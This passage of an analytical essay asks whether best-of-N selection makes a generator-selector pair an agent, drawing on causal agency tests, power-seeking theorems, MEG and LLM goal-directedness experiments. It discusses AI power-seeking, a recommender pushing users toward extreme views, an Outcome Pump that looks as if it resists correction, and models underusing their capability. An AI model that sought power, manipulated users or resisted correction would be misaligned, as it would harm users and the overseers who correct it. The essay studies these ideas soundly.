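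Jørgensen and colleagues help explain where this agent comes from by proving that grouping parts into one variable can't produce a non-trivial agent if all the parts' mechanisms are fixed, given two technical conditions on how the detailed model maps to the simpler one. In the valve pair, the generator and the selector's rule are fixed, but the experimenter changes the test valve whenever the blocked valve changes. If the experimenter rebuilt only the blocked valve, the pair would keep choosing the old plan and would not become an agent that opens the blocked valve, however many candidates the generator produced. The positive verdict therefore depends as much on the test valve continuing to match the blocked valve as on the second draw.

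### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

A system's status as an agent also depends on whether we include the people or processes that made it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with its designers. They treat AI systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy is frozen and generally will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects, so it is not an agent on its own.

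The valve pair adapts in a way the thermostat can't. A thermostat measures room temperature but can't test the effect of its own switching, so it keeps a reversed heater running while the room gets colder. The pair tries its actions out first, so if someone reverses the screw thread on both valves, plans that turn the other way start to pass, and the pair switches to them without help from its designers.

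In the LessWrong discussion, one of the authors suggested a related distinction, which they described as half-developed, between things that inherit their agency from whatever made them and "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. A spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant deciding to fight for its queen probably isn't quite one. Taken literally, this would make the valve pair with two draws more of a proper agent than the ant, because nobody has to redesign the pair when the working plan changes. I think this shows that adapting to one narrow kind of change is too weak a requirement for proper agency.

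The threshold at N = 2 exists only if we leave out the designers. With one candidate, the pair outputs whatever the ten-sided die gives. But if its designers had known that only plan 7 would ever work, they could have built a generator that always produced plan 7. If we count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, we should count the one-candidate pair and its designers as one for the same reason.

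We can also test the parts separately, still leaving out the designers. The die-like generator is never an agent, because it proposes each plan one time in ten regardless of which plan works. A language model might be one. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests that language models reach the highest of Dennett's four levels of adaptation, learning from others, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. If a language model read about the reversed thread, it might propose different plans, and the generator and selector together would then pass the test with only one candidate.

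The selector on its own is much like the thermostat, since it applies the same rule to whatever results come in. Its choices adapt to changes in the valve only if the test valve counts as part of the selector. It also never chooses a different goal. If the owner decided that the valve should stay shut, the selector would keep picking plans that open it until somebody rewrote the rule.

### Live outcomes and frozen evaluators

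Suppose a model that predicts which plans will work replaces the test valve. Its developers trained it when only plan 3 worked, so it scores plan 3 as 1 and every other plan as 0. Then the blocked valve changes so that only plan 7 works. The model's scores stay the same, and so do the pair's outputs at every N, so the pair fails the causal test with respect to the blocked valve.

The selection pressure is still 2.26 nats with 50 candidates, but the pair now opens the valve 0.06% of the time, compared with 10% for a single random draw. Two pairs can therefore be under the same selection pressure while only one of them responds to what its outputs do, so the number of candidates isn't enough to distinguish them.

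The pair with the frozen evaluator still passes the test for a different target, the evaluator's score. If the model includes that score as a variable, changing how the evaluator scores plans changes which plan comes out, so the algorithm labels the score a utility. This pair is an agent that pursues high scores, whether or not the valve opens.

In actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, the evaluator keeps learning. An actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues found two agents here. The actor responds directly only to the critic's ratings, while the critic responds to the world because it has to predict rewards accurately. They suggested that a coarser model could treat the two as a single agent pursuing reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that this simplification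 is valid for a one-step system. The critic's learning connects the actor's choices to real rewards, so freezing the critic would break that connection.

It can be hard to tell whether an evaluator is really frozen. Recommender systems that seek clicks may push users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues considered a recommender that instead optimises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Their diagram showed no incentive for the recommender to change users' opinions, so they judged the design safe in this respect.

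Kenton and colleagues found that the conclusion depends on where the click predictions come from. Developers commonly fit such a predictor to past user data. If people then began to react differently to recommendations, new data would change the predictor, which would change the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues take as evidence of goal-directed influence. Everitt and colleagues probably had a different procedure in mind, but their diagram looks the same either way. Leventov pointed out that if the predictions came from a fixed formula, there would not have to be a path from users' reactions to the recommendations.

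The same applies to a generator whose selector uses a reward model. If developers train the reward model once and leave it alone, it can't respond to later events. If they retrain it every month on real results, an experiment lasting several months will find an agent that includes the retraining, but an experiment lasting a week would find none. The length matters because a mechanism intervention is supposed to allow time for learning to finish.

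### What the retargetability theorems cover

Related work changes the system's goal, rather than the world as the causal test does, and counts how often the system ends up with more power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies decision procedures that take a target, such as a utility function, as an input. In the simplest case, a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single fixed rearrangement turns every target that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B.

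They illustrate this with Pac-Man. A ghost kills him if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. If a utility function rates death highest, swapping death's utility with that of either the cherry or the apple produces a function that favours survival. For every utility function that favours death, there are therefore at least two that favour survival. Survival counts as seeking power here because it keeps more options open.

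The theorems cover a best-of-k rule, which draws k options uniformly at random and picks the best. Suppose one set of options contains n copies of another, which for single options means that it has n times as many. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the number of rearranged utility functions for which best-of-k favours the larger set is at least n times the number for which it favours the smaller one.

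The result holds for every k ≥ 1. At k = 1 the procedure is a random choice that ignores utility, and it favours the larger set only because of its size. A procedure that always picks the worst option has the same tendency. So the theorems can't identify the point at which a generator with a selector becomes an agent, because they apply equally to pairs with no selection.

In a version of the valve example, extra selection even weakens the tendency. Suppose one plan shuts the waterworks down for good, the other nine keep it running, and someone assigns ten different scores to the plans at random. With up to six draws, the pair is more likely to keep the waterworks running under every assignment, because even a top-scoring shutdown plan comes out at most 47% of the time. With seven or more draws, shutdown is more likely if that plan has the top score, which happens in one assignment in ten.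 The theorem's nine-to-one ratio still holds, but the exceptions appear only once selection is strong enough for an unusual set of scores to make shutdown the likelier outcome.

The best-of-k result also assumes uniform draws. A language model proposes some plans far more often than others, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. A generator that proposed the shutdown plan 99% of the time would favour shutdown at k = 1 however the plans were scored.

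Turner and Tadepalli's proof about power-seeking concerns the proportion of possible targets and doesn't predict what any particular system will do. They also argue, less formally, that better reinforcement learning methods tend to be more retargetable. An early method called DQN never learned to leave the first room of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rearranging the rewards could not send it anywhere else. A method that explored more could find rewards in other rooms, and rearranging those rewards could change where it went. From this they speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that tend to seek power over the world.

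The paper lists cases in which its results don't apply or are less worrying, for example when a system is aligned with human interests or when it is retargetable over its immediate actions but not over final outcomes. In the original valve example, all ten plans are attempts to open a valve, and none leaves the generator and selector with more options afterwards. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect the pair to seek power at any N. If most of a generator's candidates did involve gaining control of something, and it drew them uniformly, the pair would usually output one of those even if the selector chose at random.

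## Graded measures of goal-directedness

The causal test gives the same result for a generator-selector pair that barely favours the working plan and for one that almost always finds it. Anyone who thinks agency comes in degrees needs a measure that separates the two. Researchers have proposed several, which give different results as N grows because each measures a different property.

### Predicting and selecting

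Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the set time. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that to be a believer is just to be a system about which the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

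A thermostat barely counts as goal-directed. Dennett imagines gradually giving one an eye to spot shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. He finds "no magic moment" at which the thermostat becomes a system that really represents the world, in a series that ends with human beings. The differences are of degree, but they are so great that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works.

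Dennett's thermostat series gives only partial support to the idea that agency grows with N, because adding candidates to the valve pair is not much like improving the thermostat. Each improvement gives the thermostat a new way to learn about the room or act on it, which ties it more closely to heating. The basic control unit could also regulate the water in a tank, but the improved one would be useless there. The valve selector is like the basic unit. If someone replaced the test valve with a test lock and the plans with keys, the same rule would pick out a working key, whether N is 2 or 50. Raising N makes the pair's output easier to predict from the goal of opening the valve, but it gives the pair no new kinds of behaviour to predict.

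W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), proposed an idea in 1956 that fits the valve pair better. He observed that solving almost any puzzle means picking one item from a set, and that many intelligence tests score how well people pick. He cautiously suggested that intellectual power might be the same as the power of appropriate selection, in which case machines could amplify it as they amplify muscle power. On this view, a pair with fifty candidates is more intelligent than a pair with two.

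Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Intelligence* credits Ashby with the phrase "appropriate selection" but adds a second ability, drawing the distinctions that create the options. In the valve example, whoever listed the ten plans drew those distinctions. Ashby's claim is also about intelligence and doesn't specify whose goal the selection serves, so it can't by itself establish that the generator and selector together have a goal.

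### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices from a goal than by chance. To make a definite prediction from a goal, we also need to know how competent the system is, since a mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it.

They therefore compare the system with the maximum entropy policy set. For each achievable average utility, this set contains the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. The set thus covers every level of competence while assuming as little else as possible. For a single decision, each policy in the set chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). If β is zero, every option is equally likely. If β is very large, the policy nearly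 always takes the best option, and if β is negative, it favors bad ones.

MEG is the score of whichever policy in the set predicts the system best:

MEG = max over π* of E[log π*(D) − log(1/k)].

Here D is the system's choice, k is the number of options, π* is a policy from the set, and E is an average over the system's actual behavior. If the system observes something before choosing, π* can depend on that observation. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

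Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and it goes the correct way 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes the correct way 80% of the time. The average log probability of that policy's predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes the correct way scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options, so the first mouse scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

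MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is at least zero and at most the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A purely random policy scores zero, and so does any system whose choices can't affect the goal. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score. If the goal is unknown, the analyst can search over many utility functions and take the highest score.

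They call this approach "gradualist" and the causal test "essentialist", and argue that a continuous measure better suits the view of agents that inspired both.

One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a simulated agent earns a reward for reaching one corner while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. The agent made a fraction ε of its moves at random and otherwise followed the best policy. Its MEG for the environment's reward was 2.4 nats at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 at ε = 0.5, and stayed below 0.01 from ε = 0.7 onwards. A search over other utility functions gave 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1, respectively.

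Another experiment used only optimal policies but made the task easier by stretching the goal from one square to four. With the known reward, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats. They fell overall because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies would succeed, though they rose at the last step. The search over utility functions gave between 32 and 36 nats for all four goal sizes. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares still predicted its moves well. For the one-square goal, the search gave 34.3 nats, less than the known reward's 37.8. This is possible because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best utility function.

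A graded measure can also change steeply. The optimal policy for the one-square goal scored 37.8, whereas a policy with one random move in ten scored 2.4. This is probably because a random move beside a cliff does a lot of harm. The policies in the maximum entropy set make most of their mistakes where mistakes do little harm, so they are poor at predicting mistakes made at random.

### The valve pair's score

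MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss best-of-N, so the figures for the valve pair are a new application of their formula. The pair outputs the working plan with probability q = 1 − 0.9^N and each of the other nine plans with probability (1 − q)/9. The maximum entropy set contains a policy with exactly these probabilities, so

MEG = log 10 + q log q + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/9).

This equals the pair's selection pressure only because the original generator draws plans uniformly. Selection pressure measures the distance from the generator, while MEG measures the distance from pure chance. The table adds two generators, one that proposes the working plan half the time and one that proposes it 1% of the time. Each spreads the rest of its proposals evenly over the other nine plans.

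| N | MEG, working plan proposed 10% of the time | Proposed 50% of the time | Proposed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.19 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| 44 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.25 |

With the original generator, MEG rises without a jump and levels off below its ceiling of log 10, or 2.30 nats. At N = 44, where the success rate first passes 99%, MEG is at 97% of that ceiling. The largest increase from adding one candidate is only 0.12 nats, at the seventh.

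The maximum score depends on how hard the task is. If five of the ten plans opened the valve, no pair could score more than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A pair with ten candidates would open this easier valve 99.9% of the time and score 0.69, less than the 0.89 it scores for opening the harder valve 65% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and this evidence accumulates with each decision. A pair with two candidates scores as much total MEG over 62 jobs as a pair with fifty candidates scores in one. Anyone using MEG as a degree of agency therefore has to compare scores per decision, because otherwise a weak selector would count as more of an agent just by doing more jobs.

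### Where the score misleads

The generator that proposes the working plan half the time has a MEG of 0.51 nats even without selection. It might reason about valves, but it could equally be a loaded die that favours plan 3 and happens to be attached to a valve that plan 3 opens, and its MEG would be the same. A pair may therefore have a high MEG even if its selector contributes nothing.

With the generator that proposes the working plan 1% of the time, raising N from 1 to 10 increases the pair's success rate from 1% to nearly 10%, but MEG falls from 0.07 almost to zero. MEG is unsigned, so it is positive whether the pair picks the working plan more often or less often than chance. Random choice would succeed 10% of the time. From N = 11 on, the pair does better than that, and MEG rises.

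The same feature lets sabotage score higher than success. Suppose a selector takes two uniform draws and keeps a failed plan whenever it can. It outputs the working plan 1% of the time and scores 0.07 nats, whereas a selector that keeps a working plan whenever it can scores 0.04. MacDermott and colleagues defend the unsigned measure by arguing that it shows how unlikely a result is to be an accident. They also offer a signed version, which is negative when a system does worse than random. On that version, the 1% generator starts at −0.07 and rises steadily as candidates are added, passing zero between ten and eleven.

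They warn that the score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. If an analyst records only whether the output works, there are two options instead of ten, and random choice would succeed half the time. The original generator, which is right 10% of the time, then scores 0.37 nats with one candidate. The score falls almost to zero with seven candidates, where the success rate is just over half, and rises to 0.66 with fifty. Changing only what the analyst records can therefore turn a steady rise into a fall and a recovery.

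The choice of target matters just as much. Any system that always does the same thing is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. If every plan opens the valve by turning its stem, by one of their theorems the pair must score at least as high for turning the stem as for opening the valve. The pair whose frozen evaluator still favours plan 3, although the valve now needs plan 7, scores only 0.10 nats at N = 50 for opening the valve (−0.10 on the signed version), but 2.26 for obtaining a high evaluator score.

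The other major limit of MEG is that it describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. The loaded die, for example, scores 0.51 on a valve that plan 3 opens, but over ten equally common valves, each opened by a different plan, it succeeds one time in ten and scores zero. The original pair keeps its whole score on the ten valves, as long as the test valve matches each one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG under interventions might overcome this limit. This would change the conditions, as the causal test does, and still give a graded result.

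### Agents and devices

A probability can also look like a degree of agency. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour. They define a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function that it optimises. They average over many possible devices and many possible agents, and ask how probable each mixture makes the outputs that the system really produced. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand,

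P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of those outputs under the mixture of agents and M_d is their probability under the mixture of devices.

Simple descriptions can get more weight in each mixture, so the result depends partly on which description is shorter. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead is purely reactive, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple.

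The valve pair is a similar borderline case. Suppose first that we compare the hypothesis "it aims to open the valve, with this success rate" with the hypothesis that the device picks plans at random. The average log-odds in favour of the agent then grow by the pair's MEG with every job. With fifty candidates, they correspond to odds of nearly 900 to 1 after three jobs. With two candidates, it takes 100 jobs to reach 39 to 1, a probability of 97%, but this probability also approaches certainty as the jobs continue. The probability measures how confident an observer should be that the tendency exists, and it can be high even when the tendency is slight.

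If the rival description is "draw N plans, test them and keep one that works", it predicts exactly the same outputs as the agent description. The probability of the agent description therefore never changes, whatever N is and however long the observer watches. It depends entirely on the weights the observer gave the two descriptions at the start. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition relative.

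In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check for consistency instead of comparing predictions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which some relevant facts are hidden. A system passes if we can interpret its internal states as Bayesian beliefs about those facts and its behaviour is consistent with how a rational agent with those beliefs and a goal would act. The result is yes or no, but it depends on the chosen problem.

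The valve pair does badly on the obvious reading, in which the hidden fact is which plan works and the goal is to open the valve. A rational agent wouldn't retest a plan that had failed, and if every test failed it would output an untested plan. The pair redraws failed plans and, when all its draws fail, outputs one of them. Nine tests are enough for a rational agent to succeed every time, because nine failures would identify the tenth plan as the one that works. The pair succeeds 61% of the time with nine draws. With fifty it rarely fails, but only because fifty draws nearly always include the working plan; it still redraws failed plans and still outputs one if every draw fails.

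### Capability and willingness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG and the agent probability mix up goal-directedness with capability. A weak system that tries hard may score below a strong one that hardly tries. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

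GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R_c is the best performance its capabilities allow. A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if they are limited.

Researchers tested eight language models in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could measure each block as often as it liked with a noisy instrument. The researchers first asked the models to estimate a single block's height, to see how accurate they could be. They then simulated how tall a tower each model would have built with that accuracy and compared this with the height of the tower it actually built. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each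 block several times, but then built a tower after measuring each one once.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o built requested arrangements almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement, which lowered its goal-directedness score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments show that a model's goal-directedness can differ from its performance. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask needs less goal-directedness than the whole task. If a model used less than its full capability on the subtask as well, they would underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

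Under this definition, the valve pair's GD depends on what counts as its capability. Suppose the pair is capable only of choosing among the N plans it has tested. It always keeps a working plan if it has one, so its GD is 1 for every N from 2 to 50. Adding candidates then increases its capability but doesn't change its goal-directedness. At N = 1 the formula gives zero divided by zero, because there is nothing to choose.

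Changing the temperature λ of a soft selector changes the goal-directedness (GD) score. When exactly one of two drawn plans works, lowering λ from 1 to 0.2 raises GD from 0.46 to 0.99. By this measure, a designer makes the generator-selector pair more goal-directed by making the selector act more consistently on its results.

But suppose the workshop has time to test fifty plans on every job, and the pair stops after N. The unused tests now count as an unused capability, like the measurements that the language models could have taken but didn't. GD is then 0.10 at N = 2, 0.62 at N = 10 and 1 at N = 50, so goal-directedness rises smoothly even though the pairs and their outputs are the same as before. The two calculations differ only in whether the extra tests were available, which nobody could discover by watching which plans come out.

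Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also argue that behaviour isn't enough to measure goal-directedness, and they examined a model's internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, move through grids towards a goal square. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Someone measuring only behaviour might attribute the drop to weaker goal-directedness.

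They then trained a classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activations, the map it seemed to be acting on. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many of the errors may have come from a poor map rather than a weak goal. Some wrong moves will fit the reconstructed map by chance, so this figure may overstate how many errors came from a poor map. Altering the activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the model was using the map the classifier found.

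The valve pair with the frozen evaluator is a simple case of a wrong map. Someone who sees only the outputs and the valve would find that the pair does slightly worse than random. They would have to inspect the evaluator to learn what the pair selects for.

Systems can also respond to goals that nobody set. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key, possibly because keys matter in most games. A score for reaching the goal square would count those moves only as errors.

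### The small-steps argument

Adding a single candidate never changes the valve pair's MEG much, so one could argue that selection never makes an agent. A generator that draws one plan blindly isn't an agent. If a pair with N candidates isn't an agent, one more candidate can't make it one, so no number of candidates can.

This has the form of the sorites paradox. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never creates one, so there would be no heaps. The argument also works in reverse. If a generator and selector with a million candidates form an agent, and removing one candidate can't change that, then a pair with a single candidate is an agent too. The same reasoning supports both conclusions equally well, so it can't be good evidence for either.

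The argument fails because it treats a small difference as no difference. The valve pair's MEG never rises by more than about a twentieth of its ceiling at any one step, yet it reaches 98% of the ceiling with fifty candidates. The same reasoning would also wrongly imply that Dennett's thermostat could never become a believer through small improvements, even if they ended in something just like a human being.

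Anyone who says a generator with a selector becomes an agent at, say, 23 candidates has to identify something that changes there besides the number of candidates. A degree of goal-directedness could have a principled cut-off if something else changed at that value, just as water turns to steam at its boiling point.

Dennett's example of a lectern suggests one possible threshold. We could predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this story gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. This sets the threshold at zero predictive gain, and above it goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

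Where that puts the valve pair depends on what the observer already knows. Knowing the goal helps an observer who otherwise assumes pure chance to predict the output from the second candidate onward, but it never helps one who knows the rule "draw N plans and keep one that works". Dennett would resist making the pair an agent for one observer and not for a better-informed one. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body without thinking of the broker as wanting to buy shares. They would still miss the real pattern that countless different movements of the fingers and voice would have placed the same order. The valve pair has a pattern of this kind, since 99.5% of possible sequences of fifty draws lead to the same output. With two draws the pattern is already present but weak, because 19% of sequences lead to that output, compared with 9% for each of the other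 plans.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter cut-off, a "unity condition" on explanations by goals. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different things it senses, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers exactly that range of behaviour. These behaviours have in common that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The valve pair fails this condition at both N = 2 and N = 50, because a single mechanism of drawing, testing and keeping explains everything it does. A generator that found quite different ways to get the water flowing, depending on what had gone wrong, might meet the condition without a selector.

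## Selection by real outcomes: skill, luck and scoring errors

In the blocked valve example, extra candidates could only help, because a plan that opened the test valve once would open the blocked valve every time. But many plans work only some of the time, and a plan may do well in a trial mostly because of luck. A score can also be wrong for other reasons. In either case, more selection pressure can make a generator with a selector worse at reaching its owner's intended goal.

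### Three ways to select by outcomes

In test-and-deploy, the technician tests the valve plans in a safe setting and then uses the winner on the real job. Any luck in the test doesn't carry over, because the winner has to succeed again on the real job.

Rewinding means returning everything to its starting state after each failure and stopping at the first success, as when a player reloads a saved game until the dice fall well. The lucky attempt is the final result, so the luck doesn't have to be repeated.

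In survivor selection, every candidate acts for real and someone keeps whichever succeeded. A company might fund fifty sales teams for a year and then keep the one that sold the most. The company also keeps that year's sales, however lucky they were, but the team can't count on the same luck next year.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined an extreme form of rewinding. His Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The device isn't sentient and doesn't plan. A user who specifies heads and then tosses a coin will see heads. Resets can also be probabilistic. If the chance of a reset is 99% after heads and 1% after tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. If the specified outcome is too unlikely, the device breaks down before producing it.

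The pump is a generator with a selector, and its generator is the whole world. It works like rewinding the world and running it again until the wanted outcome occurs, so getting a one-in-a-million outcome takes 13.8 nats of selection pressure.

In Yudkowsky's story, someone in a wheelchair wants to get their mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so they set it to make a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air.

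The pump can produce an explosion without anything in it choosing one. Suppose that without the pump, a neighbour had a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying her out, and a fatal explosion had a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her equally far. Resetting time until she is that far away makes one of the two happen, but the explosion is still ten times as likely as the rescue. If the explosion throws her further than the neighbour would carry her, it also scores higher, which increases its advantage.

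The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which almost certainly triggers a reset if anyone presses it. The button is meant to rule out any outcome the user would regret, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it. The pump only discarded the futures in which someone pressed the button, though an observer might think it was defending itself against correction.

Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. In a note added in 2024, he explained that the story is about how complex human values are, not whether an AI could understand them. The story also shows how far filtering alone can go. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls coming to see intelligence as a physical process that squeezes the future into a narrow region, a view that went beyond the idea of an agent trying to achieve its goals. The pump squeezes the future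 in this way without a model of the world or a plan.

### Conditioning on success and causing it

The pump conditions on success, which means that it produces the world as it would be if the specified outcome happened. Conditioning gives the probability that an action was taken, given that the outcome happened. A planner instead chooses an action based on how likely it is to cause the outcome.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) illustrates the difference with two levers, one of which succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Someone who pulls them equally often will find that the better lever accounts for 50.5% of the successes. Copying that mix raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. A planner with enough data would pull the better lever every time and succeed 50.5% of the time.

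Conditioning is too conservative here, but Russo proves that copying the actions in successful runs can't lower the success rate, as long as each run either succeeds or fails and success is what the owner really wants. However, successful runs contain lucky events as well as good actions, and copying the actions doesn't re-create the luck.

Graded scores cause more trouble. Suppose plan S always scores 5, while plan R scores 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. R averages 2, so a planner who wants a high average score would choose S.

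Planning as inference treats the choice of actions as a problem in probability. Levine (2018) describes a standard method in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. It adds an imaginary observation that the run was "optimal", whose probability rises exponentially with the reward, and computes which actions best fit that observation. In effect, it rates a plan by the logarithm of the average of e^score. S gets 5 and R gets 8.4, because R's rare score of 10 dominates the average. If the two plans were equally likely at first, conditioning on optimality gives R a probability of 97%.

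This happens because conditioning on the run being optimal changes the odds of the gamble as well as the choice of plan. Under that condition, R succeeds 99.98% of the time instead of 20%. Levine explains that the method in effect assumes the agent has some control over chance, which makes the agent seek risks. The fix is to hold the real odds fixed and let only the choice of plan vary. R's rating then falls to its true average of 2, and the probability of choosing R falls to 5%.

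Several other papers discuss the same problem:

- *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) warns that conditioning on a goal favours runs in which chance happens to bring the goal about.
- *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) identifies randomness in the world as the key. In a deterministic world, if the aim is just to reach one of a set of states, conditioning gives optimal choices.
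- *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the bias by inferring whole policies instead of single runs, so that expected return still decides which policies look good.
- *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) studies models such as Decision Transformer, which predict the actions that would accompany a requested total reward. They fail in a simple gambling game even with unlimited data.

Text generation avoids this problem because, as Russo points out, writing a token adds it to the text so far with no chance event in between. The problem returns when a model acts on people or machines whose responses it can't fully predict.

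The Outcome Pump avoids it too, because it controls chance. If the user asks for a score of 10, the pump will use plan R and get 10 every time. Someone who watched the pump and then tried plan R without it would average 2.

### A lucky gamble beats a reliable plan

Suppose a generator proposes S half the time and R half the time. In ordinary best-of-N with test-and-deploy, the generator-selector pair tries each candidate once, and the owner then reuses the highest scorer.

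Each draw has a 0.1 chance of being an R that scores 10, and a single such draw is enough for R to win. S wins only if nothing scored 10 and at least one candidate was S, which has probability 0.9^N − 0.4^N. Since S is worth 5 and R is worth 2 on average, the winner's expected score the next time is

2 + 3(0.9^N − 0.4^N).

| N | Chance that S wins | Winner's average score in its trial | Winner's average score when used again |
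|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 66.5% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 8.3 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 12.2% | 9.4 | 2.36 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 9.97 | 2.02 |

A few extra candidates help because S beats any R that scored 0. With more candidates, some R is likely to have been lucky. With seven or more, the winner does worse on average than a single unselected draw would, and its average approaches 2 as N grows. This decline doesn't show in the trial scores, which keep improving. If the owner could keep the winning trial itself, as with rewinding, only the trial score would matter and more candidates would always help.

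R is both worse and riskier than S in this example, but a decline doesn't require that combination. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a "paradox of selection" in which the average skill of survivors first rises and then falls as selection continues. The paradox occurs in a simple model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

Russo finds a similar rise and fall in performance as the score required for success increases. In Russo's example, one option reliably scores about 0.9, while 99 others average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable option and improves the true average score, but a very high one favours the most volatile options and makes performance worse than before any selection.

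Enough repeated trials fix the problem. If the pair tries each of ten candidates 11 times and compares their averages, each R candidate has only about a 1.2% chance of averaging above 5, and the winner's expected score rises from 3.05 to 4.83. With 1,000 candidates and the same 11 trials each, some R candidate will almost certainly be lucky enough to win, and the expected score falls to about 2.0. Increasing the trials to 51 each keeps it above 4.98. The number of trials per candidate therefore has to grow with N, but only about as fast as log N.

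The pair could also pool the results of identical plans. With 1,000 candidates tried once each, it has about 500 trials of R, enough to show that R averages 2. Best-of-N doesn't use this evidence because it treats every draw as a separate candidate. A selector that grouped candidates by plan would get better as N grew, using the same trials.

As another repair, Russo suggests turning each score into a weighted coin toss. A score of 5 out of 10 counts as a success half the time, and a score of 10 always does. Among the successes, S then outnumbers R by five to two. If the owner picks one of the successes at random, the expected score approaches 4.1 as N grows and doesn't fall. This selector applies less pressure than one that always keeps the highest score, and with many candidates it serves the owner better.

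### Errors in the scorer

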